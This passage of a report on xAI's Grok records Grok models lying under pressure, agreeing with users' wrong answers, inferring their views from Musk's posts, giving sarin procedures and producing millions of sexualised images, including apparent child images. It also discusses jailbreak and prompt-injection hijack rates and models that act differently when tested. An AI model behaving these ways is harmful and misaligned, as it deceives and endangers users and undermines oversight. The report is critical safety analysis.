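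Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the underlying design in posts reprinted in *AI #125* (Mowshowitz, 2025). He compared an AI that searches the internet and behaves worse the more people complain about it to a nuclear reactor that becomes more reactive as its coolant boils away. The new instructions blocked two searches but did not change the model's tendency to infer its identity from whatever it found online, so the next odd question might cause similar behavior.

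Neither fault was dangerous in the way that help with a weapon would be, but ordinary users found both within days by asking one-sentence questions. Asking a new model for its views on divisive subjects is not an unusual test. If xAI ran this test before the release, either the testers missed the problem or the company released the model anyway.

### The companions

In the week after the launch, xAI released Companions to subscribers, a set of animated characters that speak with the user. The best known was Ani, a young woman drawn in anime style. Users soon extracted her instructions, in which xAI told the model to act as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend in a codependent relationship, expect undivided adoration and be extremely jealous. xAI also told it to be sexually explicit, take the initiative most of the time, and avoid asking whether the user was comfortable with a subject.

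The companions raise a different problem from the MechaHitler posts, because Ani behaved as xAI intended. By mid-2025 many people worried that lonely or vulnerable users could become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and xAI had written dependence and jealousy into the character's description. Tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons or cyberattacks don't cover this kind of harm.

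Critics also asked how xAI would keep children away from her. Grok had a mode for children, but someone who had just tried the feature pointed out that the company had no real way to know whether a minor was using it. Six months later Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok with accounts set up for ages 13 to 17. It found poor age verification and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". The rating covers all of Grok, including its image generator, not only the companions.

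### What Barak and Marks alleged

In mid-July two safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI. One was Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI. He wrote in a thread on X that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers, but that the company's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible" and MechaHitler was "the smallest problem".

He wrote that Grok 4 had no system card and that xAI had released no information about any safety tests or dangerous capability evaluations. He was less certain about xAI's internal work, saying only that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". He said the model gave advice about chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He compared it with R1, an easily jailbroken model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, saying that R1 at least sometimes needed a jailbreak while Grok apparently did not. He also wrote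 that the companion mode was designed to amplify the worst existing problems of emotional dependence.

Barak argued that safety work mattered even if Grok 4 itself could do little damage. In his view, everyday safety, such as preventing hate speech, requires much of the same work as preventing catastrophes such as engineered diseases, though people often separate the two. For both, a company has to evaluate its model, publish the results, research remedies and watch the model after release. He concluded that companies that don't practise on the smaller problems will be badly prepared for larger ones. The July incidents fit this argument fairly well. Better monitoring might have cut short the MechaHitler posts, and xAI would need the same staff and systems to notice somebody using Grok to plan an attack.

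Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, criticized xAI for launching Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing", which he called "reckless" and a break with the practices of other major developers. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* also quotes Marks's stronger claim that other companies "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", and that xAI did not.

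That sentence combines two accusations. Marks was right if he meant that xAI had not both tested its model and documented the results, because it had published nothing. But he could not have known from outside that xAI had done no tests at all, if that was what he meant. xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks denied that broader claim, writing on X that it was "false" that the company had run no dangerous capability evaluations.

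Hendrycks was in a position to know, and as the director of an AI safety nonprofit he had a lot to lose by inventing tests. But he also advised xAI, the company he was defending. His statement is reasonable evidence that xAI did some testing, but it gives almost no detail. It would be true whether xAI spent an afternoon on one multiple-choice test of biological knowledge or a month on careful work with outside virologists.

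"One wonders what evals they ran, whether they were done properly," Marks wrote, and whether the results called for extra safeguards. He also cited the searches for Musk's opinions as an example of worrying behaviour that xAI had not documented and users had to find for themselves.

xAI did not answer Nolan when she asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed or whether the company would release one. Its silence is hard to put down to lack of time. In the same week it published a long account of the MechaHitler posts and a shorter one of the surname and Musk searches, both with details of the instructions involved. It could explain itself when it wanted to, and on the tests for severe risks it left the explaining to an unpaid-for sentence from an adviser.

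Barak had some outside support on the safeguards. An anonymous researcher who tested Grok 4 reported on the forum LessWrong that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails".

### Competitors as critics

Barak and Marks worked for companies that compete with xAI for customers, investors, staff and government contracts. That July, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar deals. Senator Elizabeth Warren later questioned xAI's contract in a letter. Companies competing for this work benefit if a rival is seen as reckless. Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post about Grok because he worked at a competitor, but that "it's not about competition" and he didn't want Grok to fail.

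A commercial motive might explain why the two men complained, but it doesn't make their complaints false, and most of what they alleged can be checked without trusting either of them. Willison, an independent developer, had noticed the missing model card on 10 July. Anyone could read the companions' instructions. Any subscriber could test the claim that Grok 4 gave dangerous advice, and at least one outsider did.

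Self-interest could more easily have affected how the researchers compared xAI with other companies. Barak wrote that every other frontier developer, including his own employer, at least published a model card with some evaluations. This made the industry sound more consistent than it was. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Marks was more candid and conceded that Google and OpenAI also "have issues." Nolan also cited the Future of Life Institute's safety index from that summer, which found that no major AI company was adequately addressing the risks of its models.

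OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 is partly reasonable, because a company learns less about severe risks from testing a model that is weaker than one it has already tested. But such an exception depends on the company's own judgement of what counts as frontier, and a developer in a hurry might stretch it. xAI could not have used that exception, because it had just told the public that Grok 4 was the smartest AI in the world.

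Customers have nothing to read on release day whether a report is late or missing, and if the tests turn out to be poor, people are already using the product. Google's customers were in that position in March. A late report still lets readers check the tests afterward. A company that expects to publish also has a reason to do the tests properly, because its staff know that critics will read the results.

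In July 2025 nobody outside xAI knew whether it would publish safety results for Grok 4. The company had never published any for Grok-2 or Grok 3, and its revised safety framework was two months overdue. That same week, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to make public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company needed time for more safety tests. Published weights cannot be recalled, so OpenAI had a stronger reason to wait than xAI did. Still, xAI had not delayed Grok 4, even though it was released a day after the MechaHitler posts.

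xAI did publish a model card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. On publication, then, Grok 4 ended up among the late reports, and the complaint that it had no card was true only for those six weeks. Barak's complaints about dangerous advice and the companions did not depend on a card, and publishing one did not answer them.

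## xAI's risk framework and first model cards, August to December 2025

xAI put the same date, 20 August 2025, on its finished Risk Management Framework and on the Grok 4 model card, which came 42 days after the model. Outsiders could now compare a Grok model's test results with limits that the company had set for itself. Three more cards followed by mid-November. The framework lasted a little over four months, until xAI (2025) replaced it with a new one dated 31 December.

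### Risks and tests

Like the February draft, the finished framework covers malicious use and loss of control. xAI reasoned that the many disasters these could cause depend on a smaller number of model behaviours, so it tests those behaviours. For instance, better hacking skills would make a model more dangerous if it escaped control but would give a bioterrorist little extra help.

xAI sorted these behaviours into three groups. Abuse potential is how easily people can get a model to do something harmful, with or without a jailbreak. Concerning propensities are bad tendencies of the model itself, such as lying or sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Dual-use capabilities are knowledge and skills that serve both peaceful and harmful ends, such as virology.

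The framework is most detailed on biological and chemical weapons. It lists five steps at which Grok should refuse detailed help:

- planning a pathogen or chemical weapon
- getting around controls on supplies and equipment
- acquiring or making listed pathogens and chemical agents
- understanding how to alter traits such as how easily a pathogen spreads
- carrying out certain laboratory methods, such as growing viruses in animal cells

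xAI drew up the list with SecureBio, the American standards agency NIST, the think tank RAND and EBRC, a consortium of biological engineers. Filters look for these topics in users' conversations and return a short refusal when they find one. The approach doesn't require Grok to recognise a terrorist. Someone building a weapon has to get through several difficult steps, and the filters are supposed to withhold help at those steps from everybody.

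xAI had no such list for cyberattacks. It relied on what it called its basic refusal policy, under which Grok declines requests that show a clear intent to commit a serious crime. It justified this by citing outside tests in which its models remained worse than human professionals at combining many software flaws into one attack. For nuclear and radiological weapons it ran no tests. It argued that governments keep the sensitive information secret and the materials under guard, so a chatbot adds little.

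xAI called loss-of-control scenarios speculative and hard to specify. It measured deception and sycophancy because either might make loss of control more likely. It also acknowledged that, in any test of this kind, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Two thresholds and no named decision-maker

The framework contains two numerical risk thresholds. Grok may answer "less than 1 out of 20" restricted requests on a private set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio. Its dishonesty rate on MASK, the honesty benchmark from the draft, must be "less than 1 out of 2". xAI planned to add more thresholds later. It had dropped the draft's example limits on virology, hacking and other dangerous knowledge, so the finished framework sets no limit on a model's knowledge or capabilities.

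To stay within the thresholds, xAI trains its models to refuse, restates the rules in the system prompt, and filters requests or answers. Vetted users, such as safety auditors and large business customers, may get answers that others can't. The framework also keeps the draft's exception for easily available information.

The framework is vaguest about who makes decisions. xAI wrote that it designates "risk owners" but did not name them, give their positions or say whether they could stop a release. It promised only to "balance various factors" when deciding on a release, and it kept the draft's option of releasing a model whose benefits seem to outweigh the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by AI Lab Watch, summarized the passage on releases as "we may do various things depending on the situation". The framework also says xAI "may" contact the police, cut off accounts or shut down the system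 if it learns of an imminent catastrophe.

xAI called the two limits its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which implies that a model over either limit should not go out. But nothing in the framework requires anyone to hold such a model back, although xAI had promised in Seoul to do so.

### How MASK works

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built MASK. xAI's own adviser, Dan Hendrycks, helped to design the test. Most of the questions are public and other researchers can repeat the test, so his involvement is no reason to distrust the scores.

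Each question in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concerns a fact that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The testers first give the model a pressure prompt, such as the tourist's question about woolly mammoths. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. For example, some prompts ask the model to defend an earlier falsehood, while others ask it to make up statistics or finish a misleading draft.

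The testers then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. A second AI model reads all the answers and identifies which version of the fact each one supports, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the belief.

An answer that is wrong but matches the model's belief counts as a mistake, not a lie. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies either, nor do statements about facts on which the model's neutral answers disagree. The automatic grading is fairly reliable, agreeing with Ren and colleagues' hand labels for 150 examples 86.4% of the time.

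xAI used the 1,000 public questions. Grok 4 scored 0.43, which means that it contradicted its own belief on about 430 of them. It did not necessarily answer the other 570 honestly, because that number includes evasions, refusals and questions on which it had no stable belief. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.49, or about 490 lies. The limit is fewer than 500, so it passed by about ten answers. With 1,000 questions the margin of error is roughly three percentage points in either direction, so on another set of similar questions the same model might well have failed.

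xAI's way of calculating the rate also makes it easier for a model to pass, because it counts questions on which the model has no consistent belief and so cannot lie. If Grok 4.1 had no consistent belief on 100 of the 1,000 questions, for example, it would have lied on 490 of the other 900, or 54%. The real figure is unknown because xAI published only the overall rate.

Ren and colleagues designed MASK's situations to provoke lies, so a score of 0.49 does not mean that Grok lies in half of its ordinary conversations. Most models lied often in the test. In early 2025 the researchers measured a rate of 44.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the ten models whose rates they listed, only DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 would have exceeded xAI's limit. A limit that most models already met can identify an unusually dishonest model, but it puts no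 pressure on a company to do better than its competitors.

### What the cards reported

The table shows the main results from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (all 2025). Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper, quicker version of Grok 4. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the model when it reasons before answering and the second is for when it answers immediately. A rate of 0.43 means 43%, and a lower number is safer in every row.

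| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Harmful requests answered after a user's jailbreak | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Malicious tasks carried out with tools (AgentHarm) | 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.04 |
| Successful hijackings by hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
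| Dishonesty (MASK) | 0.43 | 0.47 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.46 |
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.23 |
| Political bias | 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.89 | not reported |
| Virology Capabilities Test (experts: 0.22) | 0.60 | 0.55 / not reported | 0.61 / not reported |

Of the four cards, only Grok 4's was late. The cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 are dated 19 September and 17 November, the days xAI announced those models. The card for the programming model Grok Code Fast 1 is dated 26 August, two days before the release date reported in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI releases agentic coding model* (2025). In the autumn of 2025, therefore, the complaint that xAI released models without a safety report was no longer true of its main language models.

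The Grok 4 model card confirmed that the model had potentially dangerous knowledge of biology. Grok 4 scored far above human experts on the virology test, and the version on xAI's website scored higher still, at 71%. Grok 4 also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. xAI concluded that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". Its case for offering the model therefore depended on the model's safeguards.

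With those safeguards, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's tests. But xAI tested the versions "now available" to customers in August, and did not state in the card whether it had run the same tests before the July release. It did admit that earlier generations of Grok would help with serious crimes and were easy to hijack. The results therefore don't refute Boaz Barak's complaint that Grok 4 gave dangerous advice when it came out. xAI may have fixed the problem in the intervening six weeks.

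The refusal results also contained a mistake. xAI had described a test in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, but while preparing the Grok 4.1 card it found that it had used only the English requests for its earlier cards. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests when reasoning and 5% when not. xAI rightly disclosed the error and warned against comparing the new results with the old ones. But nobody had caught it in the Grok 4 results, and people who wrote to Grok in other languages had been using a model whose refusals in those languages xAI had not measured.

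Dishonesty and sycophancy rates both rose between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. Dishonesty went from 43% to 49% with reasoning and 46% without. Sycophancy rose more, from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. In the sycophancy test, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen, and the testers check whether the model agrees.

xAI printed Grok 4's scores next to the new ones but did not comment on the increase. It wrote instead that training Grok 4.1 to be honest had lowered its lying rate and that similar training had reduced sycophancy. Both statements may be true if the comparison is with the same model before that training, for which the card gives no figures. The rise in sycophancy may be related to xAI's main aim for Grok 4.1, more natural and fluid conversation, since people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them.

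Grok 4 Fast scored much worse than Grok 4 on political bias. xAI tested for it by asking paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and having another model judge whether the two answers differed in tone. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (a significant difference), Grok 4 averaged 0.36 and Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.79 with reasoning. The Grok 4.1 card doesn't report a score, which is an odd omission given that xAI advertises Grok as truth-seeking and runs it on a social network.

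### Models over the limit

The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after xAI's framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, the first breach of the MASK threshold. xAI released the model anyway and did not mention the threshold in the card.

xAI gave a reason for thinking the score harmless, which was that the model was meant for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model knew less about weapons and hacking than Grok 4. These are sensible things to consider, but the framework makes no exception for programming models. AI Lab Watch objected that the limit applied whatever a model's capabilities or purpose. xAI also acknowledged elsewhere in the card that people could use the model for general chat.

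A programming model may need more scrutiny for loss of control, because it runs commands and changes files on its own. The same card shows that hidden instructions hijacked Grok Code Fast 1 in 26.9% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI still wrote that its safeguards helped the model refuse almost all harmful requests, "even under adversarial attack by prompt injection or jailbreaks".

Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning, with a rate of 63%. xAI knew that adding a few sentences to the system prompt, telling Grok to answer truthfully and not mislead the user, cut that rate to 54%, and cut the rate with reasoning from 47% to 21%. The company left those sentences out of the prompt it used and recommended that developers add them if truthfulness was especially important to them. Yet xAI had written in its framework a month earlier that it uses the system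 prompt to instruct its models not to deceive.

Elsewhere in the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI claimed to have included an honesty instruction. The card also refers once to "Grok 4 Code", a different model. Both mistakes look like text left over from copying an earlier card. They are consistent with a few people producing these documents in a hurry, though larger teams make such mistakes too.

It is unclear whether Grok met the other threshold. The Grok 4 card does not give a result for the restricted biology and chemistry questions. The closest figures are in the Grok 4.1 card, which reports results for the filter that screens users' requests. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and almost none of the chemistry ones, both below 1 in 20. When the testers disguised the requests with prompt injection, it missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. These figures do not prove a breach,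 because Grok may have refused some of the requests that got past the filter. But the framework does not specify whether the limit applies to disguised requests, which someone seeking a weapon would presumably try.

### AI Lab Watch's criticism

The most detailed critique of these documents, on Zach Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch, called the framework "dreadful" and said that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. Researchers worry most about a model with goals of its own that behaves well until it has the chance to pursue them. Such a model would have every reason to be honest in a test. MASK instead detects a model that follows instructions too readily and supports a false claim because its assigned role calls for it.

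A model could therefore be dangerous despite a low score, or score high only because it is too obedient. AI Lab Watch added that a 50% threshold would be far too lenient even if MASK measured the right thing, and that training models to score well on the test makes the score less informative. It preferred methods that don't depend on a single score, such as Google DeepMind's plan to limit the damage a model could do even if it had bad intentions, and Anthropic's plan to audit its models for hidden problems.

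This part of the criticism is persuasive because, in xAI's own results, a few sentences in the system prompt more than halved Grok 4 Fast's lying rate. The instruction probably changed how the model understood its task, and there is little reason to think that it would also remove a hidden goal. Ren and colleagues claimed less for MASK than xAI did. They presented it as a measure of honesty and wrote that models should be honest by default, without elaborate prompting.

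AI Lab Watch also found the safeguards weak. After xAI published its near-perfect refusal rates, Grok 4 still complied with a one-sentence request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. It refused about a week later. Quick testing suggested that xAI had begun blocking certain words, and the company later published new instructions against misuse that it had apparently added to the system prompt in late August.

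The site suspected that xAI's test contained only requests that stated an intent to do harm. The Grok 4 card supports this, because xAI described the test as a set of requests "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes. The sarin request stated no intent, so Grok could pass the test and still answer it. But the filters should have caught the request however it was worded, since the framework's list of restricted steps covers sarin. Either the filters were not yet working as described or they missed an obvious case.

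The cards report automated tests against fixed lists of jailbreaks, but AI Lab Watch wanted people to attack the finished product and publish what they found. Once a user discovers a jailbreak that works on every question, the number of others that fail matters little. xAI also had no published plan for noticing new jailbreaks and responding to them quickly. Still, AI Lab Watch considered misuse through a company's own service a relatively small risk, because companies can stop offering a model if the harm becomes serious. It was more worried that xAI was unprepared for models that might act against people.

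It rejected xAI's claim that its security could stop determined criminals from stealing its models. xAI offered no evidence for the claim. On the day xAI made it, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later, Musk said that an engineer had taken all of the company's code. Neither incident involved a stolen model, but if one employee can take all of a company's code, the company will struggle to keep out criminals who bribe or blackmail an employee.

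The first version of the Grok 4 model card described tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in making a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. On 21 or 22 August, xAI deleted that paragraph and the institute's name without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. It kept the more reassuring statement that third-party testing had found Grok 4 weaker than human professionals at hacking.

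AI Lab Watch did not know why xAI had made the change and called it somewhat suspicious. xAI may have had an innocent reason, such as an agreement that required the institute's consent. The deleted paragraph is the best evidence that xAI had let qualified outsiders test Grok 4 for severe risks. It also supports Hendrycks's statement in July that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations, so removing it weakened xAI's defence.

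AI Lab Watch blamed much of this on staffing. It wrote that xAI had "only a few safety staff", and so did no safety research and could carry out only the simplest safety measures. The post gives no headcount or source. AI Lab Watch also doubted that more staff would have been enough, because the company seemed to lack the understanding or the will to use them. xAI did not reply.

### The case for a number

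The best argument for the MASK threshold is that outsiders can check whether xAI meets it. AI Lab Watch could point to a breach by Grok Code Fast 1 because xAI had committed to a specific number and then published a worse one. Nobody could have shown a breach if xAI had only promised to keep deception "acceptably low".

Some competitors had no such number. In its framework, Google DeepMind described warning signs of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, but expressly declined to set criteria for how much of that risk was acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparison of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They found that numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities were rare. They gave xAI 25% on whether its framework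 defines a standard that protections against loss of control must meet. Anthropic received 10% and eight companies received zero.

But a numerical limit is useful only if it measures something relevant and exceeding it has consequences. The MASK threshold did poorly on both counts, and xAI released two of the four models even though they exceeded it. Outsiders also need the test to stay the same from one model to the next, but xAI was using a modified version of MASK by the time of its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The 1-in-20 limit was better in principle because it concerned a real danger and was much stricter. It would have been one of the more useful commitments in the industry if xAI had published a clear result for each model, both with and without disguised requests.

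### Scores for 12 frameworks

SaferAI's researchers scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification (whether a company knows what could go wrong), risk analysis and evaluation (whether it has decided how much risk is too much), risk treatment (the safeguards and the checks that they work), and risk governance (who makes the decisions and who can challenge them).

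xAI scored 16% overall, which put it level with the chipmaker Nvidia in joint eighth place. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Dimension | xAI | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
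| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 16% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

All the companies scored low, and xAI was only two points below the median, so its framework looks less unusual than AI Lab Watch's verdict suggests. But the median includes companies such as Naver, Magic and Cohere, which were not building the most capable models. Among the five companies that Stelling and colleagues counted as leading in capabilities, xAI came last, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The 54% figure also means that xAI could have more than tripled its score by copying what other companies had already published, which weakens the excuse that nobody yet knows how to write a good framework.

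The researchers called xAI's list of five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon the industry's leading practice, and gave it 75% for protecting employees who report concerns. xAI scored lowest of the 12 companies in risk treatment, with zero for security measures because it had asserted that its security was appropriate without describing it. It also scored zero on the criteria for a senior risk officer, a management committee on risk and reporting risks to the board. xAI had thought carefully about how someone might misuse Grok but had written little about how it would check its safeguards or who would be responsible for them.

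The study has limits. It grades documents, so a company can score badly despite strong practices if its framework is short, or score well with a long framework it ignores. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers gave xAI no credit for numerical limits on safeguards against misuse, although its 1-in-20 limit appears to be one. That criterion carries little weight, so a different mark would not have substantially changed the results.

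Stelling and colleagues also compared the August framework with the February draft and found that xAI had weakened several promises without explaining why. In the draft, xAI said it would notify the police immediately of an imminent threat, but in the final version it said only that it "may" do so. It also committed in the draft to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version said only that it may show them unredacted documents. The second change was more damaging because the questions used to test Grok against the 1-in-20 limit are private. Without outside testers, the public has to trust xAI about whether Grok stays within that limit.

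## The sexualised image scandal, December 2025 and after

The numerical limits in xAI's August framework covered biology, chemistry and honesty, but not images. In the last days of December 2025, large numbers of people on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures appeared to show children. The episode is mainly evidence that Grok's safeguards were weak, but it also raised the question of whether xAI had too few staff to prevent it or had chosen to allow it.

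### Image editing on X

Grok had been altering photographs this way for months. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on an interview with someone who worked on the image generator and had often seen requests to "undress" a person since the spring of 2025. This person estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Users also complained publicly, and one June post about the practice drew more than 27 million views.

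In December xAI merged its editing tools into X, making them available to anyone with an account. Newswav dates the new feature to 29 December. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman herself might see it along with other readers. Users no longer had to find a specialist website or save and upload the photo. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works".

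X had filters against child sexual abuse material, but they mostly worked by comparing each picture with a database of images already known to be illegal. This is effective when people share the same files repeatedly. It fails against a picture Grok has just made, because no database contains it. Checking the original photo doesn't help either, since it was usually innocent.

To stop new images, a company needs either a filter that detects what a picture shows or a model that refuses the request. A person's age is difficult to judge from a picture, and consent is impossible. A company can avoid both judgments by refusing every request to undress a real person. The biggest AI companies have typically set strict limits on editing pictures of people.

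Grok's published instructions were much looser. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, which says the system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and explained that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. Such a line has an innocent use, because people often call adult women girls and a model that refuses whenever it sees the word is irritating. But in a tool that can undress people in photographs, the same line tells the model to ignore one of the few signs that a person may be underage.

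### How many images

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

The figure of 3 million sexualised images is an extrapolation from a sample. The CCDH sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in that period and sorted them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to the full number gives about 3 million.

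Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that Grok produced one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds, and 190 sexualised images a minute overall. These rates are averages over eleven days, based on 23,000 images of children and an estimated 3 million sexualised images in total. The true rate was probably higher on some days and lower on others.

Sampling error in the total is fairly small, because a random sample of 20,000 puts the 65% within about one percentage point. The number for children is less certain. It is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could matter more. The sample contained almost 12,900 sexualised images of adults, and mistaking one in 500 of those adults for a child would add about 26 images to the 100. Mistaking teenagers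 for adults would instead hide real cases.

A picture also doesn't show whether the person in it is real or agreed to the edit, so the 3 million can't all be counted as non-consensual images of real people. The 23,000 can't all be counted as illegal either. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That treats an estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image met a legal definition. The count covers only X, though, and Grok's own website and app produced more graphic material. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics recovered about 800 items from the website and app, and judged that almost a tenth showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activities.

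Two other counts suggest that the CCDH's estimate was of the right order of magnitude. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) calls its own estimate conservative. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Count by | Period | What it covered | Images | Average per hour |
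|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of adults and children | 3 million | 11,400 |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | at least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 161,000 | 6,700 |

The three estimates used different definitions and periods, so some disagreement is expected. Even the lowest rate far exceeds what human moderators could review one by one.

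### xAI's response

At first xAI barely responded. Journalists who wrote to the company received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". At the start of January, X's safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The statement held users responsible and announced no change to Grok. On 2 January Musk posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. He also posted repeatedly about how fast Grok's usage was growing.

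On 9 January X stopped Grok's account from making images for anyone without a paid subscription. This was arguably a safety measure, since police can trace subscribers' payment details, but it left a large gap because people who didn't pay could still use the "Edit image" button on X and Grok's separate website and app. Virginia later argued that the change hadn't stopped the abuse and that "it simply made that generation profitable".

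Five days later X announced that it would block users from creating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". xAI was to do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make such images in the app after the announcement.

Musk wrote on the same day that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The CCDH had counted sexualised images, not only nude ones, so his statement doesn't contradict it, but it doesn't address most of the complaint either. He added that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, because its principle is to obey the law of each country or state, and that xAI immediately fixes any bug that "adversarial hacking" exposes. However, many of the requests were short, plain and public, and needed no hacking.

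xAI could also have foreseen that a company that allows whatever the law hasn't yet forbidden will usually act late. Laws on AI-made sexual images were new or still missing in many places. Britain's ban on creating them came into force only during the scandal, and the European Union's ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026.

In March xAI extended the subscriber-only limit on Grok's image generator to its website and app. In June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

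The company continued to blame users. In July it sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children, as 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026) reported. Such a lawsuit may deter some people, but a company can't sue over every image when there are thousands an hour. When two states sued the company in November, it condemned such content and promised to pursue the people responsible, according to Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026).

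### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted within days, but most of the legal proceedings were still open in early December 2026.

| Authority or claimant | Action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Ended the block on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Ended the block on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Ended the block on 21 January |
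| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Deciding whether X broke the law |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January | No outcome reported |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation in late January | No decision |
| British and Irish data protection regulators | Opened investigations in February | No outcome reported |
| Paris prosecutor | Searched X's office on 3 February | Investigating judges in charge since May |
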